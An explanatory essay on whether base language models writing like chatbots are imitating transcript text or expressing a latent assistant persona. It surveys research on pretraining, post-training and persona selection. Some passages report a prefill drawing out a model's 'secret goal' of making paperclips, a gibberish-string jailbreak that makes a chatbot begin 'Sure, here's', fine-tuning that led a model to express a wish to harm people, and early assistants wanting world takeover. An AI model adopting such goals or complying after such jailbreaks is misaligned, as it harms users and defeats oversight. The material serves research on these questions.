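# When a base model writes like a chatbot: imitation of a kind of text, or an assistant persona already present

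## Base models, chatbots and the question

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as base models, and later training turns them into conversational assistants. But given a suitable opening text, a base model can write replies much like a chatbot's even without that later training. It may be imitating a kind of document common in its training data, or it may already contain something like an assistant character.

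### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Given any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens.

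Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in the document. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the next word was "participants", the loss is about 2.5 in natural logarithms for a predicted probability of 8%, and about 6.9 for a probability of 0.1%. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and papers. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next word is already in the text.

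To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. Nothing in this loop separates a question from an answer, or the user's words from the model's.

Developers call this first phase pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, use "base model" only for a model that has been through pretraining and no later phase. In practice, a model called "base" can also have seen a good deal of assistant-like text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion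 more, in which they deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare for later training.

### What post-training adds

Post-training is everything done to turn a base model into a chatbot. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining and changes only the documents. According to Barolo, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations. Newer systems often use millions, many of them synthetic.

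Preference training ranks acceptable replies against each other, which demonstrations don't do because they only show what a reply looks like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and training then adjusts the language model's parameters so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct, replaces the reward model.

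The order of these stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models from checkpoint to checkpoint. OLMo 2 7B goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 8B has reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. One line of Olmo 3, "RL-Zero", applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. It is useful here because it separates the effect of rewards from the effect of copying demonstrations.

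Pretraining takes up most of the schedule. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of base-model training and about nine days of post-training, which include repeated runs to find good settings. But days of computing are a poor measure of what a model has learned, and a short stage can still change behaviour a great deal, so the difference in length doesn't show that post-training only rearranges what was already there.

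### Personas, chat templates and prefills

Much of the text that a base model learns to predict is written or spoken by somebody, such as a novelist, a forum user or a character in a story. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what Linda and David want and believe.

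A persona is the set of traits, beliefs and manner of speech that a model can give to a speaker in its text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. By this definition, a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona, provided their underlying values stay consistent. Base models can pick up on such characteristics from very little text. In Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B identified the journalist Timothy B. Lee from 143 words of an article published after the model's release, although it did not imitate his writing well.

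A chatbot has to keep to one persona, and its software has to track who is speaking. The software does this with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, the conversation is still a single sequence of tokens that the model continues. The markers are conventions, and two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, use different ones. Either model would perform drastically worse with the other's markers. The template normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

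Experimenters often give a base model a homemade version of this, with plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant". The model can then write either side of the conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes prompts that end at the user's label, so that the base model writes the human's side.

A prefill is the opening of a reply, which the experimenter supplies and the model must continue. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a data format, and the experimenter starts the reply with the first characters of a JSON record so that the model continues in that format. Prefills can also draw out content. Marks and colleagues began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a post-trained model, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock motive of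 rogue AIs in fiction. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal. Prefills are problematic as evidence because they supply part of the answer, as this one did by stipulating that the model had a secret goal. The same problem applies to every prompt given to a base model, because each is in effect a prefill.

### One prompt, two continuations

Understanding AI illustrates the effect of layout with the question "What's the capital of France?" Given only the question, a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, as a web page of quiz questions would. With the label "User" before the question and "Assistant" after it, the model gives the correct answer and then writes the user's next question.

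Real outputs are messier. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reports a test of the base model Ministral-3-8B-Base on the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The model produced part of a homework-help web page, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from November 2013, but listed no causes.

The dialogue version appears in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (2025), a programmer's blog post. The prompt introduces a transcript of a conversation between a helpful bot and a human, who asks for a synonym for "bright". In the bot's turn, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small base model, wrote that brightness is a synonym for illumination and added an explanation. It then wrote another user turn asking the same thing. The answer is bad because it offers a noun for an adjective, but it reads like a chatbot's reply. Given the same prompt, four versions of GPT-2,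 OpenAI's model from 2019, produced blank turns, a text emoticon, strings of question marks and the statement that bright is a synonym for bright.

A prompt's layout still matters after post-training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without a chat template. The model treated the request as a line in a Jupyter notebook, a file type that mixes code and text, and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem.

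### The assistant prompt of 2021

Researchers were prompting base models to act as assistants before ChatGPT existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) used models of up to 52 billion parameters and a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen fictional conversations between a human and an AI assistant. Two of the researchers had written these conversations in a fairly ad hoc way. The researchers added each new request after the fourteenth conversation, as the start of a fifteenth, and the model wrote the assistant's reply.

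The GitHub user jareddk has posted the prompt. It opens by describing an assistant that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". Sample conversations follow in which the assistant behaves this way, on subjects from salt in pasta water to nested dictionaries in Python. When asked about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996, the assistant first recommends Google or Wikipedia. When pressed, it says what it recalls and asks the user to double-check. None of the samples shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompted models showed some tendency to avoid harm. Without the prompt, the models would not keep to the dialogue format.

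In 2021, the prompt had to spell out both the format and the character. Prompts have since become shorter. In *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*, an experimenter gave the base model of DeepSeek v3.1 a single sentence announcing a conversation between a human and a named AI assistant, and collected 50 completions for each of three names. Chatbot transcripts have also become common on the web, and researchers have gathered large public collections, such as WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A recent base model that writes in the assistant voice (text that reads like a chatbot's reply, whatever produces it) may therefore be reproducing earlier chatbots.

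### The two explanations

According to the simulation account, a base model writes in the assistant voice because it infers from the prompt that the document is a chatbot transcript and continues it as it would any other document. The rival explanation is that the base model already contains a latent persona, an assistant character that is present before post-training and that the dialogue layout merely brings out.

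The two explanations overlap. In both, a base model can write an assistant's lines, so it must represent that character somehow. They differ on whether the assistant has any special standing among the many characters the model can write. According to Understanding AI, a base model has no default personality. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer essay, describes how a base model enacts the assistant as "pure roleplay", but also traces the character to personas learned in pretraining.

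The answer affects how we understand post-training. Post-training might create the assistant's character, select and combine one from personas that the base model can already produce, or only strengthen a character that was already there. The University of New Mexico's explainer leans towards the first view. It calls the assistant personality "designed, not discovered" and credits the people who write demonstrations and rate outputs. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines existing personas. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives their view some support. It reports that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits form early in pretraining and still influence behaviour when researchers apply them to the post-trained model. But finding directions for traits in a base model does not show that those traits are already combined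 into an assistant character.

The answer also determines what an auditor can learn from a base model. If post-training creates the chatbot's character, the auditor will learn about the base model's abilities but little about how the chatbot will behave. If post-training selects a character the base model can already produce, the auditor can map the range of characters, including the unpleasant ones, but can't tell which of them the chatbot will resemble. An auditor could hope to infer some of the chatbot's values in advance only if the base model already has an assistant persona.

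Minder and colleagues tested part of this by planting a persona during pretraining. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person reflections, written to follow a list of values, into about a tenth of the documents. Every model then went through identical post-training. Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining did better on unseen moral dilemmas than models trained on them only at the end, by 19 percentage points on the measure of risky choices. So two chatbots with the same post-training can differ in their values because their base models differed. However, the researchers used a special assistant marker to build in this persona, so the result does not show that ordinary base models contain one. The benefit also shrank when the post-training dialogues did not match the planted persona, so even here an auditor would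 have needed to see the post-training data as well as the base model.

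## How predicting a document can produce an assistant

A base model gets a text without a label for its author or purpose, yet the next words depend heavily on both. "The patient presented with" continues differently in a hospital record than in a medical thriller, so a model that can tell the two apart will predict better. The simulation account treats chatbot transcripts as one more kind of text that a model can learn to recognize.

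### Authors and characters

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that a language model can infer things about a text's likely writer, such as their beliefs and goals, and use them to predict the rest of the text. During training, the model sees only the traces that those beliefs and goals leave in the writing. Marks and colleagues draw on this paper and on a similar idea published the same year by the pseudonymous writer janus. They compare a base model to an author who must understand the psychology of the characters in a story.

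The account's vocabulary comes from janus. The simulator is the network that produces the text, and a simulacrum is a character that appears in it. One simulator can produce a pirate, a physicist and a chatbot, even in the same story. Pretraining does not reward it for favoring any of them. The training documents stay the same whatever the model predicts, so it can't lower its loss by steering a conversation, and the loss is calculated the same way for a kind speaker and a cruel one. A base model that writes a helpful assistant therefore need not have any general tendency to help.

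*You've never talked to a language model* (2023), an essay on Bing Chat and ChatGPT, argues that the model is in effect predicting both sides of a chat, although the software lets it write only one. According to the essay, the chatbot is a fictional character, and mistaking it for the model is like mistaking Hamlet for a real person. Base models visibly predict both sides when they go on to write the user's next question.

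### The mixture formula

The account can be written as a formula:

next-token probability = sum over document types z of P(z | text so far) × P(next token | z, text so far)

The first factor is the probability that the text belongs to a given type, such as a chatbot transcript, a novel or a page of quiz questions. The second is the probability of the next token given that type. The assistant voice appears when the first factor is high for chatbot transcripts, because assistant-like words are likely in them and rare in most other texts.

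New evidence changes the first factor according to Bayes' rule, which is simplest to state in odds. The new odds that the document is a transcript are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is in a transcript than in other documents.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that a text is a chatbot transcript start at 1:99. The text then contains a phrase that is 2,000 times more likely in transcripts than elsewhere, perhaps a line announcing a conversation with an AI assistant. The odds rise to 2,000:99, or a probability of about 95%. A chapter heading then suggests that the text is a novel. Its likelihood ratio of 1:100 lowers the odds to 20:99, or about 17%. Suppose also that a reply opens with "Great question!" 30% of the time in transcripts and 0.1% of the time elsewhere.

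| Evidence so far | Odds of a transcript | Probability of a transcript | Probability of "Great question!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:99 | 1% | 0.4% |
| A phrase typical of transcripts | 2,000:99 | 95% | 29% |
| The same phrase, then a chapter heading | 20:99 | 17% | 5% |

The voice should fade as the evidence for the genre weakens, and it shouldn't persist once that evidence is gone. The first contrary cue shouldn't eliminate it, though, since 5% is still far more than 0.4%.

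The model's own words also become part of the text it predicts from. Suppose that in the last row the model writes "Great question!" That phrase is 300 times more likely in a transcript, so the probability that the document is a transcript rises from 17% to about 98%, and the rest of the reply will probably sound like a chatbot despite the chapter heading. In the 95% of samples without the phrase, the probability drops to about 12%, so the average over all samples is still 17%. One long conversation in which a base model keeps up the assistant voice against contrary cues is therefore weak evidence of a persona. An experimenter needs to draw many samples from the same prompt and look at how each one begins.

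Marks and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain one way to bypass a chatbot's safety training. Attackers can use a computer to search for a near-gibberish string that makes the chatbot begin its reply with a phrase like "Sure, here's". After that opening, the most plausible continuation is one that complies.

The formula is mathematically true of any model, because any set of probabilities can be split up over any complete list of non-overlapping types. It helps explain base models only if the types are real kinds of text in the training data and their weights reflect how common each type is and how well it fits the prompt. The likelihood ratios also can't be looked up separately and multiplied. A novel about an AI may well contain both the announcement and the chapter heading, so the ratio for the heading has to take the announcement into account. The assistant voice would also be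 quite likely in such a novel, so a test that uses fiction to weaken the voice needs fiction without a chatbot.

The formula also describes only the network's behaviour. A network could produce these probabilities without storing a list of document types or a number for each one. In a narrow test, learned associations between particular phrases might give the same output as an explicit estimate of the genre. We could distinguish the two mechanisms only with evidence from inside the network.

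### What "only predicting" leaves open

A model that only predicts text could still have something stable behind its assistant voice. Marks and colleagues point out that to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of multi-digit multiplication. Predicting a speaker is similar, because somebody who hedges in a first reply will probably hedge in the tenth, and a model that keeps track of this will have a lower loss than one that starts afresh with each reply.

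The formula can take this in by splitting up its second factor in the same way:

P(next token | transcript, text so far) = sum over characters c of P(c | transcript, text so far) × P(next token | c, transcript, text so far)

If the transcripts in the training data came from many different kinds of chatbot, the character would vary from sample to sample unless the prompt established which kind was speaking. If most of them came from one chatbot, or from several that behaved in much the same way, the model would assign nearly all the probability to a single character before the reply began. The simulation account would then predict a detailed and consistent assistant with favourite phrases and a usual way of refusing requests.

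A base model that writes a consistent assistant character in chatbot transcripts could be imitating that kind of text or expressing a persona already present. An assistant voice could help distinguish these explanations if it persisted where little in the text suggests a chatbot transcript, or if it appeared more often than we would expect from the training data. Even then, "latent persona" might refer to several claims, some stronger than others.

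A predicted character can also be steady in some respects and undecided in others. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. An honest player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of one need not have settled on anything. It only has to give answers that fit the earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The text has narrowed down the possible objects without selecting one, and the same can be true of a character's opinions or history. If a base model's assistant names a favourite book, asking once won't show whether the model had already settled on that book or picked it on the spot.

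Mistakes are ambiguous for a related reason. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, may have believed it too, or may have used the number for some purpose outside the story, such as a coded message. When a small base model is asked for a synonym for "bright" and gives "brightness", it may not have learned a better answer, or it may have predicted what a poor chatbot would say. The second explanation is less likely for a post-trained chatbot, because its developers have trained it to give good answers. Either is possible for a base model, so an experimenter who wants to find out what the model has learned has to try prompts in which the speaker is plainly competent.

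### The persona selection model

*janus simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, extends the simulation account to ChatGPT. It argues that GPT can only simulate, and that punishing it for simulating bad characters makes it simulate good ones, until it only ever simulates a single character. Its author had previously thought that training turned the simulator into something else, such as an agent that pursues helpfulness.

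Marks and colleagues develop a more careful version of this idea in their persona selection model. They propose that pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, which contains many hypotheses about the character who speaks in the assistant's turns. That character might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, raising the weight of hypotheses under which the assistant would have given that reply and lowering the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which version of the assistant appears. They recommend predicting a chatbot's behavior by asking what the assistant character would do.

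In their shorter account, Marks and colleagues say that post-training fleshes out the base model's role-play without fundamentally changing the character's nature. When they write of "the Assistant" before post-training, they mean a role for which the base model has many candidates, most of them based on people, rather than one finished assistant. This is much closer to the simulation account than to the idea of a latent persona.

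*preface to simulacra and simulators*, a later assessment of janus's early work, describes how developers train a base model, prompt it to simulate a chatbot, and then apply rewards and punishments until that character is fully developed and has become the default. The prompt is necessary because reinforcement learning needs an assistant character to work on. This is a good reason to think that the role exists before the reinforcement learning begins. It doesn't show how developed the character is at that point, because a crude version would be enough to start the process.

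Marks and colleagues are careful about what the persona selection model does not claim:

- Post-training can teach new abilities. No persona from pretraining knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, and on their view the network learns that the assistant knows it.
- The assistant need not be one coherent persona in every context. If a prompt contains a long run of examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, it gives the network overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.
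- The network can drop out of character, and can also play the character badly.
- The traits of the assistant may not explain everything a chatbot does.

The main evidence for Marks and colleagues' account is that training a model on one narrow habit can change its behavior in other areas. For every training example, they ask what sort of character would reply that way, and expect the assistant to become more like that character. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying that the United States had 38 states. In another, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then expressed a wish to harm people. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider effect went away, although the code in the training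 examples was essentially the same. This fits their account, since writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest malice.

A third experiment more directly tests what document prediction can do. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of German replies. Descriptions of a character were enough to change how the model played it, as one would expect if the model writes the assistant from what documents say about it. But all three experiments involve further training, so they show how a model revises a character and leave open how much of the assistant was there before that training.

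The insecure-code result also fits the persona selection model less neatly than it seems to. Most insecure code on the web comes from careless programmers, not saboteurs, so the theory could also have explained the trained model becoming merely careless. However, the security holes in the training examples were inserted for no apparent reason, which looks more like malice than carelessness. The bird names are stronger evidence, since few people today use 19th-century names for birds and it is hard to see what character the model could have inferred other than someone from that century.

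The theory is most flexible when it explains strange output as the network playing the assistant badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to combine two beliefs about the assistant, that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and that it is knowledgeable. This is possible, but a theory that can attribute any strange output to a poor performance is difficult to refute, so researchers need to write down its predictions before they see the results.

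### Who else might be in control

Marks and colleagues also ask whether anything besides the assistant character steers a chatbot's behaviour. One extreme view is that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. This is the usual view of base models. The opposite view is that the network is an alien agent wearing the character as a mask, often called a "shoggoth" after a monster in horror fiction. Post-training may give the network some aims of its own, and a coin-flip test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turn.

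One of their intermediate possibilities matters for base models in particular. A network that predicts a whole document also predicts its plot, which can change a character in ways the character never intended. They give the example of a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt, as the hero of the television series *Breaking Bad* does. People mostly post chatbot conversations that went wrong or made them laugh, so transcripts on the web probably contain more drama than ordinary use does. A base model trained on them might write a polite assistant for several turns and then have something go wrong. An auditor could easily mistake this for a hidden trait of the assistant, when it comes from the kind of story people tell about assistants.

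### The void

If a base model writes the assistant by predicting a character, it needs some basis for predicting what that character would say. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that this character was highly underspecified at first. The first developers had base models continue conversations with a kind of AI that did not yet exist. The training data held no records of how such an AI talks, and the developers' description covered little beyond being helpful, honest and harmless, so the models had to fill in the rest of the personality.

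In a comment under the essay, *the void*'s author says that most or all of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants come either from choices people made early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or from models trying to fill in details that nobody had specified. The author also advises against having the assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor, partly because this makes the character even vaguer. Knowing that a speaker is a doctor narrows down what they are likely to say next, but knowing that a speaker is a text predictor hardly does, because a text predictor can produce anything.

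The sample conversations in the prompt that Askell and colleagues used in 2021 contained no refusals, yet the prompted models tended to avoid harm. They must have got this tendency from the prompt's general description of the assistant, from other text in the training data, or from both.

When a base model writes an assistant, it may be simulating a stereotype. According to *alignment fine tuning is character writing*, a base model told to play a vaguely described persona falls back on crude stereotypes. The post reports that the model played a character much better when the prompt included the full text of a story about her. It could then answer as she would, even on subjects far from the story. For an AI assistant, the available stereotypes include the helpful human expert and the machines of science fiction. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express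 a desire to take over the world and make paperclips, which probably comes from the science fiction stereotype.

Another candidate is an earlier chatbot. Replying to nostalgebraist, janus wrote that language models are deeply influenced by the traces previous models have left in their training data, more than by any particular discussion of AI. janus imagined base models that play Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whenever they have to act as a chatbot. There is some evidence that models pick up earlier assistants this way. *What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?* cites the model card for Claude 4, in which Anthropic reports that an early version sometimes produced text resembling published transcripts from an experiment on an earlier Claude model. This shows that transcripts of one assistant can resurface in a later one, though it isn't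 a clean test of a base model because the early version was already partly trained as an assistant.

A base model may also be simulating nobody in particular. Each sample may invent a different character, and the impression of a single one may come from the few traits the samples share, such as politeness and frequent use of lists. Repeated sampling could test this. If the model invents a new character each time, the samples should agree only on what the prompt and genre determine, whereas copies of one earlier chatbot should also agree on small, arbitrary details.

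Two replies to the essay give reasons to draw weaker conclusions from it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that underspecified personas are not unique to language models. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work out the details later. If he is right, a character that starts out vague can still become real and stable. A commenter writing as evhub doubted that discussion of AI in the pretraining data ultimately matters much. In a toy model with one good and one bad persona, more talk of dangerous AI might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, but post-training would far outweigh that shift.

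That second argument applies to finished chatbots. Two bits multiply the odds by four, enough to turn an even chance into 80%, and a base model has had no post-training to outweigh this shift. What people have written about AI should therefore show more clearly in a base model's assistant than in a chatbot's.

The assistant character is also described more fully than it used to be. Developers now publish long descriptions of how their assistants should behave, and the web is full of examples. It's less clear that these descriptions and examples form one consistent character. In April 2026 nostalgebraist published observations, acknowledged as subjective, under a title describing assistant personas as increasingly incoherent.

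The void argument makes it implausible that the base models of 2021 contained a finished latent assistant, because their training data included hardly any such character. It doesn't rule one out in later base models. A model pretrained on millions of replies from post-trained chatbots could learn a detailed assistant from them before its own post-training begins.

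## What would count as a persona already present

People who say that a base model already contains an assistant may be making any of three claims. The capacity claim is that the model can play an assistant when the prompt calls for one. The shared-representation claim is that the model uses a single internal structure for the assistant wherever the character appears, whether in a chat log, a short story or a forum post. The default claim is that the assistant appears when nothing in the text calls for it, persists when the text calls for someone else, or influences text written in another voice.

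Proponents of the simulation account accept the capacity claim, can accept the shared-representation claim, and reject the default claim. The disagreement is therefore about the default claim, although much of the evidence people cite concerns the other two.

### Capacity

Hardly anybody disputes that a base model can write like a chatbot. In *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*, the whole prompt was one sentence, and we would expect a model that has read many chatbot transcripts to need roughly that little.

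A network also needs little special structure to play an assistant on request. A LessWrong discussion of Marks and colleagues' model describes a network with one general "author simulator" and other circuitry that selects which properties of an author to feed into it. The assistant would be one group of settings (helpful, polite, an AI) and a nurse would be another, with no part of the network specific to the assistant.

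Claims about capacity can be detailed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, define a base model's "alignment prior" as the range of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona. They measured it with 4,174 questions that put an AI in a tempting position, such as designing its own successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. A base model could choose the misaligned action every time and still never write as an AI unless the prompt asked it to. We can therefore learn from such findings what the model's assistant is like, but not whether that assistant has any special standing.

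### Shared representation

It is efficient for a network with limited capacity to learn politeness or expertise once and reuse it for every speaker who has it, so the simulation account can explain shared structure. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for directions in models' internal activity that correspond to different characters, and found one main direction that tracks how assistant-like a character is. Marks and colleagues describe the same direction in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. A base model could use this direction for both a librarian and a chatbot, with its activity shifting along it only when the text suggests such a speaker.

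To support the shared-representation claim, researchers need to show that the structure is the same across contexts and specific to the assistant. They could use chat transcripts to find a direction in the model's activations, then add it while the model writes a story or a letter. If the speaker in the letter becomes helpful and well organised, the direction carries over from chat to other text. If the speaker also starts to mention being an AI, the direction probably represents more than a generic helpful professional.

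A direction alone is weak evidence of a persona, because models form directions for many things they read about often. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A simple linear representation of a relation reliably appeared once its paired terms had occurred together often enough, on average about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B and 2,000 times for GPT-J. They did not study characters, but if characters behave similarly, a model trained on the modern web should have clear directions for chatbots and for other common characters, such as pirates.

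### Default

The claim that the assistant "appears without cues" needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose that 2% of a model's training documents are chatbot transcripts, and that an experimenter draws 1,000 samples from it with no prompt. The simulation account predicts about 20 transcripts, give or take nine or so. A count of 25 would be consistent with that prediction, but 200 would need explaining. The default claim is best understood to mean that the assistant turns up more often than the training data and the text so far would lead us to expect.

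To count as evidence of a persona already present, the chatbot voice also has to persist through more contrary cues than the mixture formula predicts. The formula already allows for the voice to continue after a single chapter heading.

The baseline is hard to establish. Researchers can count the transcripts in the training data only if the developers have released it, as Olmo 3's developers have. Even then, a count may mislead, because data used late in training can have an outsized influence. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect on the assistant's behaviour by changing only the final 10% of base-model training. Experimenters should also sample from the model's unaltered probabilities. Lowering the "temperature" setting, as many users do, favours likely tokens over unlikely ones and can make a common kind of text look like a default.

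There is a theoretical reason to expect no default persona in a base model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that during pretraining a model isn't trained on the consequences of its own outputs, so it has no incentive to treat any character's words as its own actions. Post-training usually trains only the assistant's turns and often selects replies by a criterion other than likelihood, such as human approval. They suggest that this could turn a model that simulates the assistant into one that "enacts" it, by recognising when it is producing its own text and settling in advance on what it will say.

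Pretraining also penalises a default directly, though only slightly. Suppose that an assistant speaks in 1% of the documents that open in a certain way, but the model expects one in 10% of them. The average extra loss is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) − 0.01 × ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.07

per document. The total loss on a document of a thousand tokens is typically well over a thousand, so the penalty is tiny. Training pushes against a default, but a modest one could survive as an error that the model never had much reason to correct. Whether base models have one is therefore an empirical question.

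### Why one consistent transcript settles nothing

Suppose a base model keeps up the assistant voice for thirty turns. A latent persona could explain this, but a good imitator of chatbot transcripts would do the same. If a consistent transcript has a 95% chance under one explanation and a 97% chance under the other, observing it hardly changes the odds between them.

Nobody would conclude that a model had been a pirate all along because it talked convincingly like one for thirty turns. The assistant persona seems different partly because it is the character we usually see when we use a language model.

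A base model may sound like the same chatbot across many transcripts only because the chatbots in its training data were alike, so this consistency doesn't show that a persona was already present. To find out whether the persona is the model's default, experimenters have to change the kind of document and see which of the chatbot's traits remain.

### Comparing the assistant with other characters

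An experimenter could give a base model prompts of equal length for an assistant, a nurse and a pirate, interrupt each conversation with the same misleading cue, and count how many samples stay in character. If the assistant stays in character more often than the others, that difference needs explaining. If all three stay in character at similar rates, the experimenter has measured how the model handles characters in general.

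The characters should be about equally common in the training data, but counting their names isn't enough to check this. Merullo and colleagues found that the quality of a representation correlated more strongly with how often two terms appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject appeared at all (0.66). The nearest equivalent for characters is probably the amount of text in which they speak. Many pages mention nurses without quoting one, while a chatbot transcript may be mostly the chatbot's own words.

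Using both distinctive and less distinctive characters also helps avoid mistaking an easily detected voice for a persistent one. A pirate can be recognizable from a few words, while a nurse giving careful advice may sound much like an assistant.

Controls of this sort have already changed how one result is interpreted. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models are more certain of the next token when they read their own text than when they read another model's. The same was true when every model played a pirate or a scientist, so the effect isn't unique to the assistant. The assistant still had an advantage, though a smaller one than the original comparison might suggest.

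In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had a post-trained Llama model play 22 characters, from a librarian to a dragon, and asked it in each role whether it had written a given summary. A formula that used the assistant as a fixed point of comparison predicted the answers of the more distinctive characters well. The formula was less accurate overall when he replaced the assistant with any of the other characters.

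In G.'s setup, however, the assistant is also what the model plays when nobody has assigned it a character, and he measures the internal distance of every other character from it. Some of the assistant's special role might therefore come from the model's uninstructed state. A base model would allow a cleaner test, because its uninstructed state differs from its assistant. Researchers could measure distances from the average of all the characters, so that the method doesn't place the assistant at the centre from the start.

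### Comparing the base model with its post-trained version

If a test finds no default in a base model, the test may be too weak to detect one. Running it on the post-trained version checks for this, since a default is most likely to exist there. The comparison should use plain text for both models, because a base model has not learned a chat template and might fail for that reason alone.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, uses a coin-flip test to check whether the assistant's preferences affect what a model writes as the user. In the user's message, a coin flip decides whether the user will request a harmless task or a harmful one, and the message stops just before the result. A model only predicting the user should treat the coin as fair. If it favors the result that leads to the harmless task, the assistant's preferences may be affecting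 the user's words. Nguyen reports that most post-trained models lean this way, while base models stay close to even.

A model might also favor "heads" regardless of the task, or favor whichever task comes first. Nguyen used four versions of each pair of tasks, switching both the order of the tasks and the side of the coin. If a model answers "heads" 70% of the time regardless of the task, it picks the harmless task 70% of the time in half the versions and 30% in the other half, averaging 50%. Pairing each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones gave 400 prompts. Because the prompts reuse the same 20 tasks, Nguyen widened the error margins instead of treating them as 400 independent observations.

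When a test finds no effect in a base model, researchers should report how large an effect they can rule out. A small test can find "no significant bias" even if the model has a default half as strong as a chatbot's. Where developers have released checkpoints from each stage of post-training, researchers can also see when an effect first appears. An effect that is absent in the base model and appears after preference training is hard to attribute to a persona the base model already had.

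Even a post-trained model may have only a partial default persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that internal features linked to the assistant stay active when such a model role-plays other characters, but disappear at two of the three depths examined when the model tells a story. A base model could likewise pass one test for a default persona and fail another.

### Comparing models with and without chatbot text

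*llms roleplay characters* notes that today's models, unlike the first chatbots, have plenty of training data about the assistant persona. Researchers could test what difference this makes by training two otherwise identical models, one with chatbot text removed from its data.

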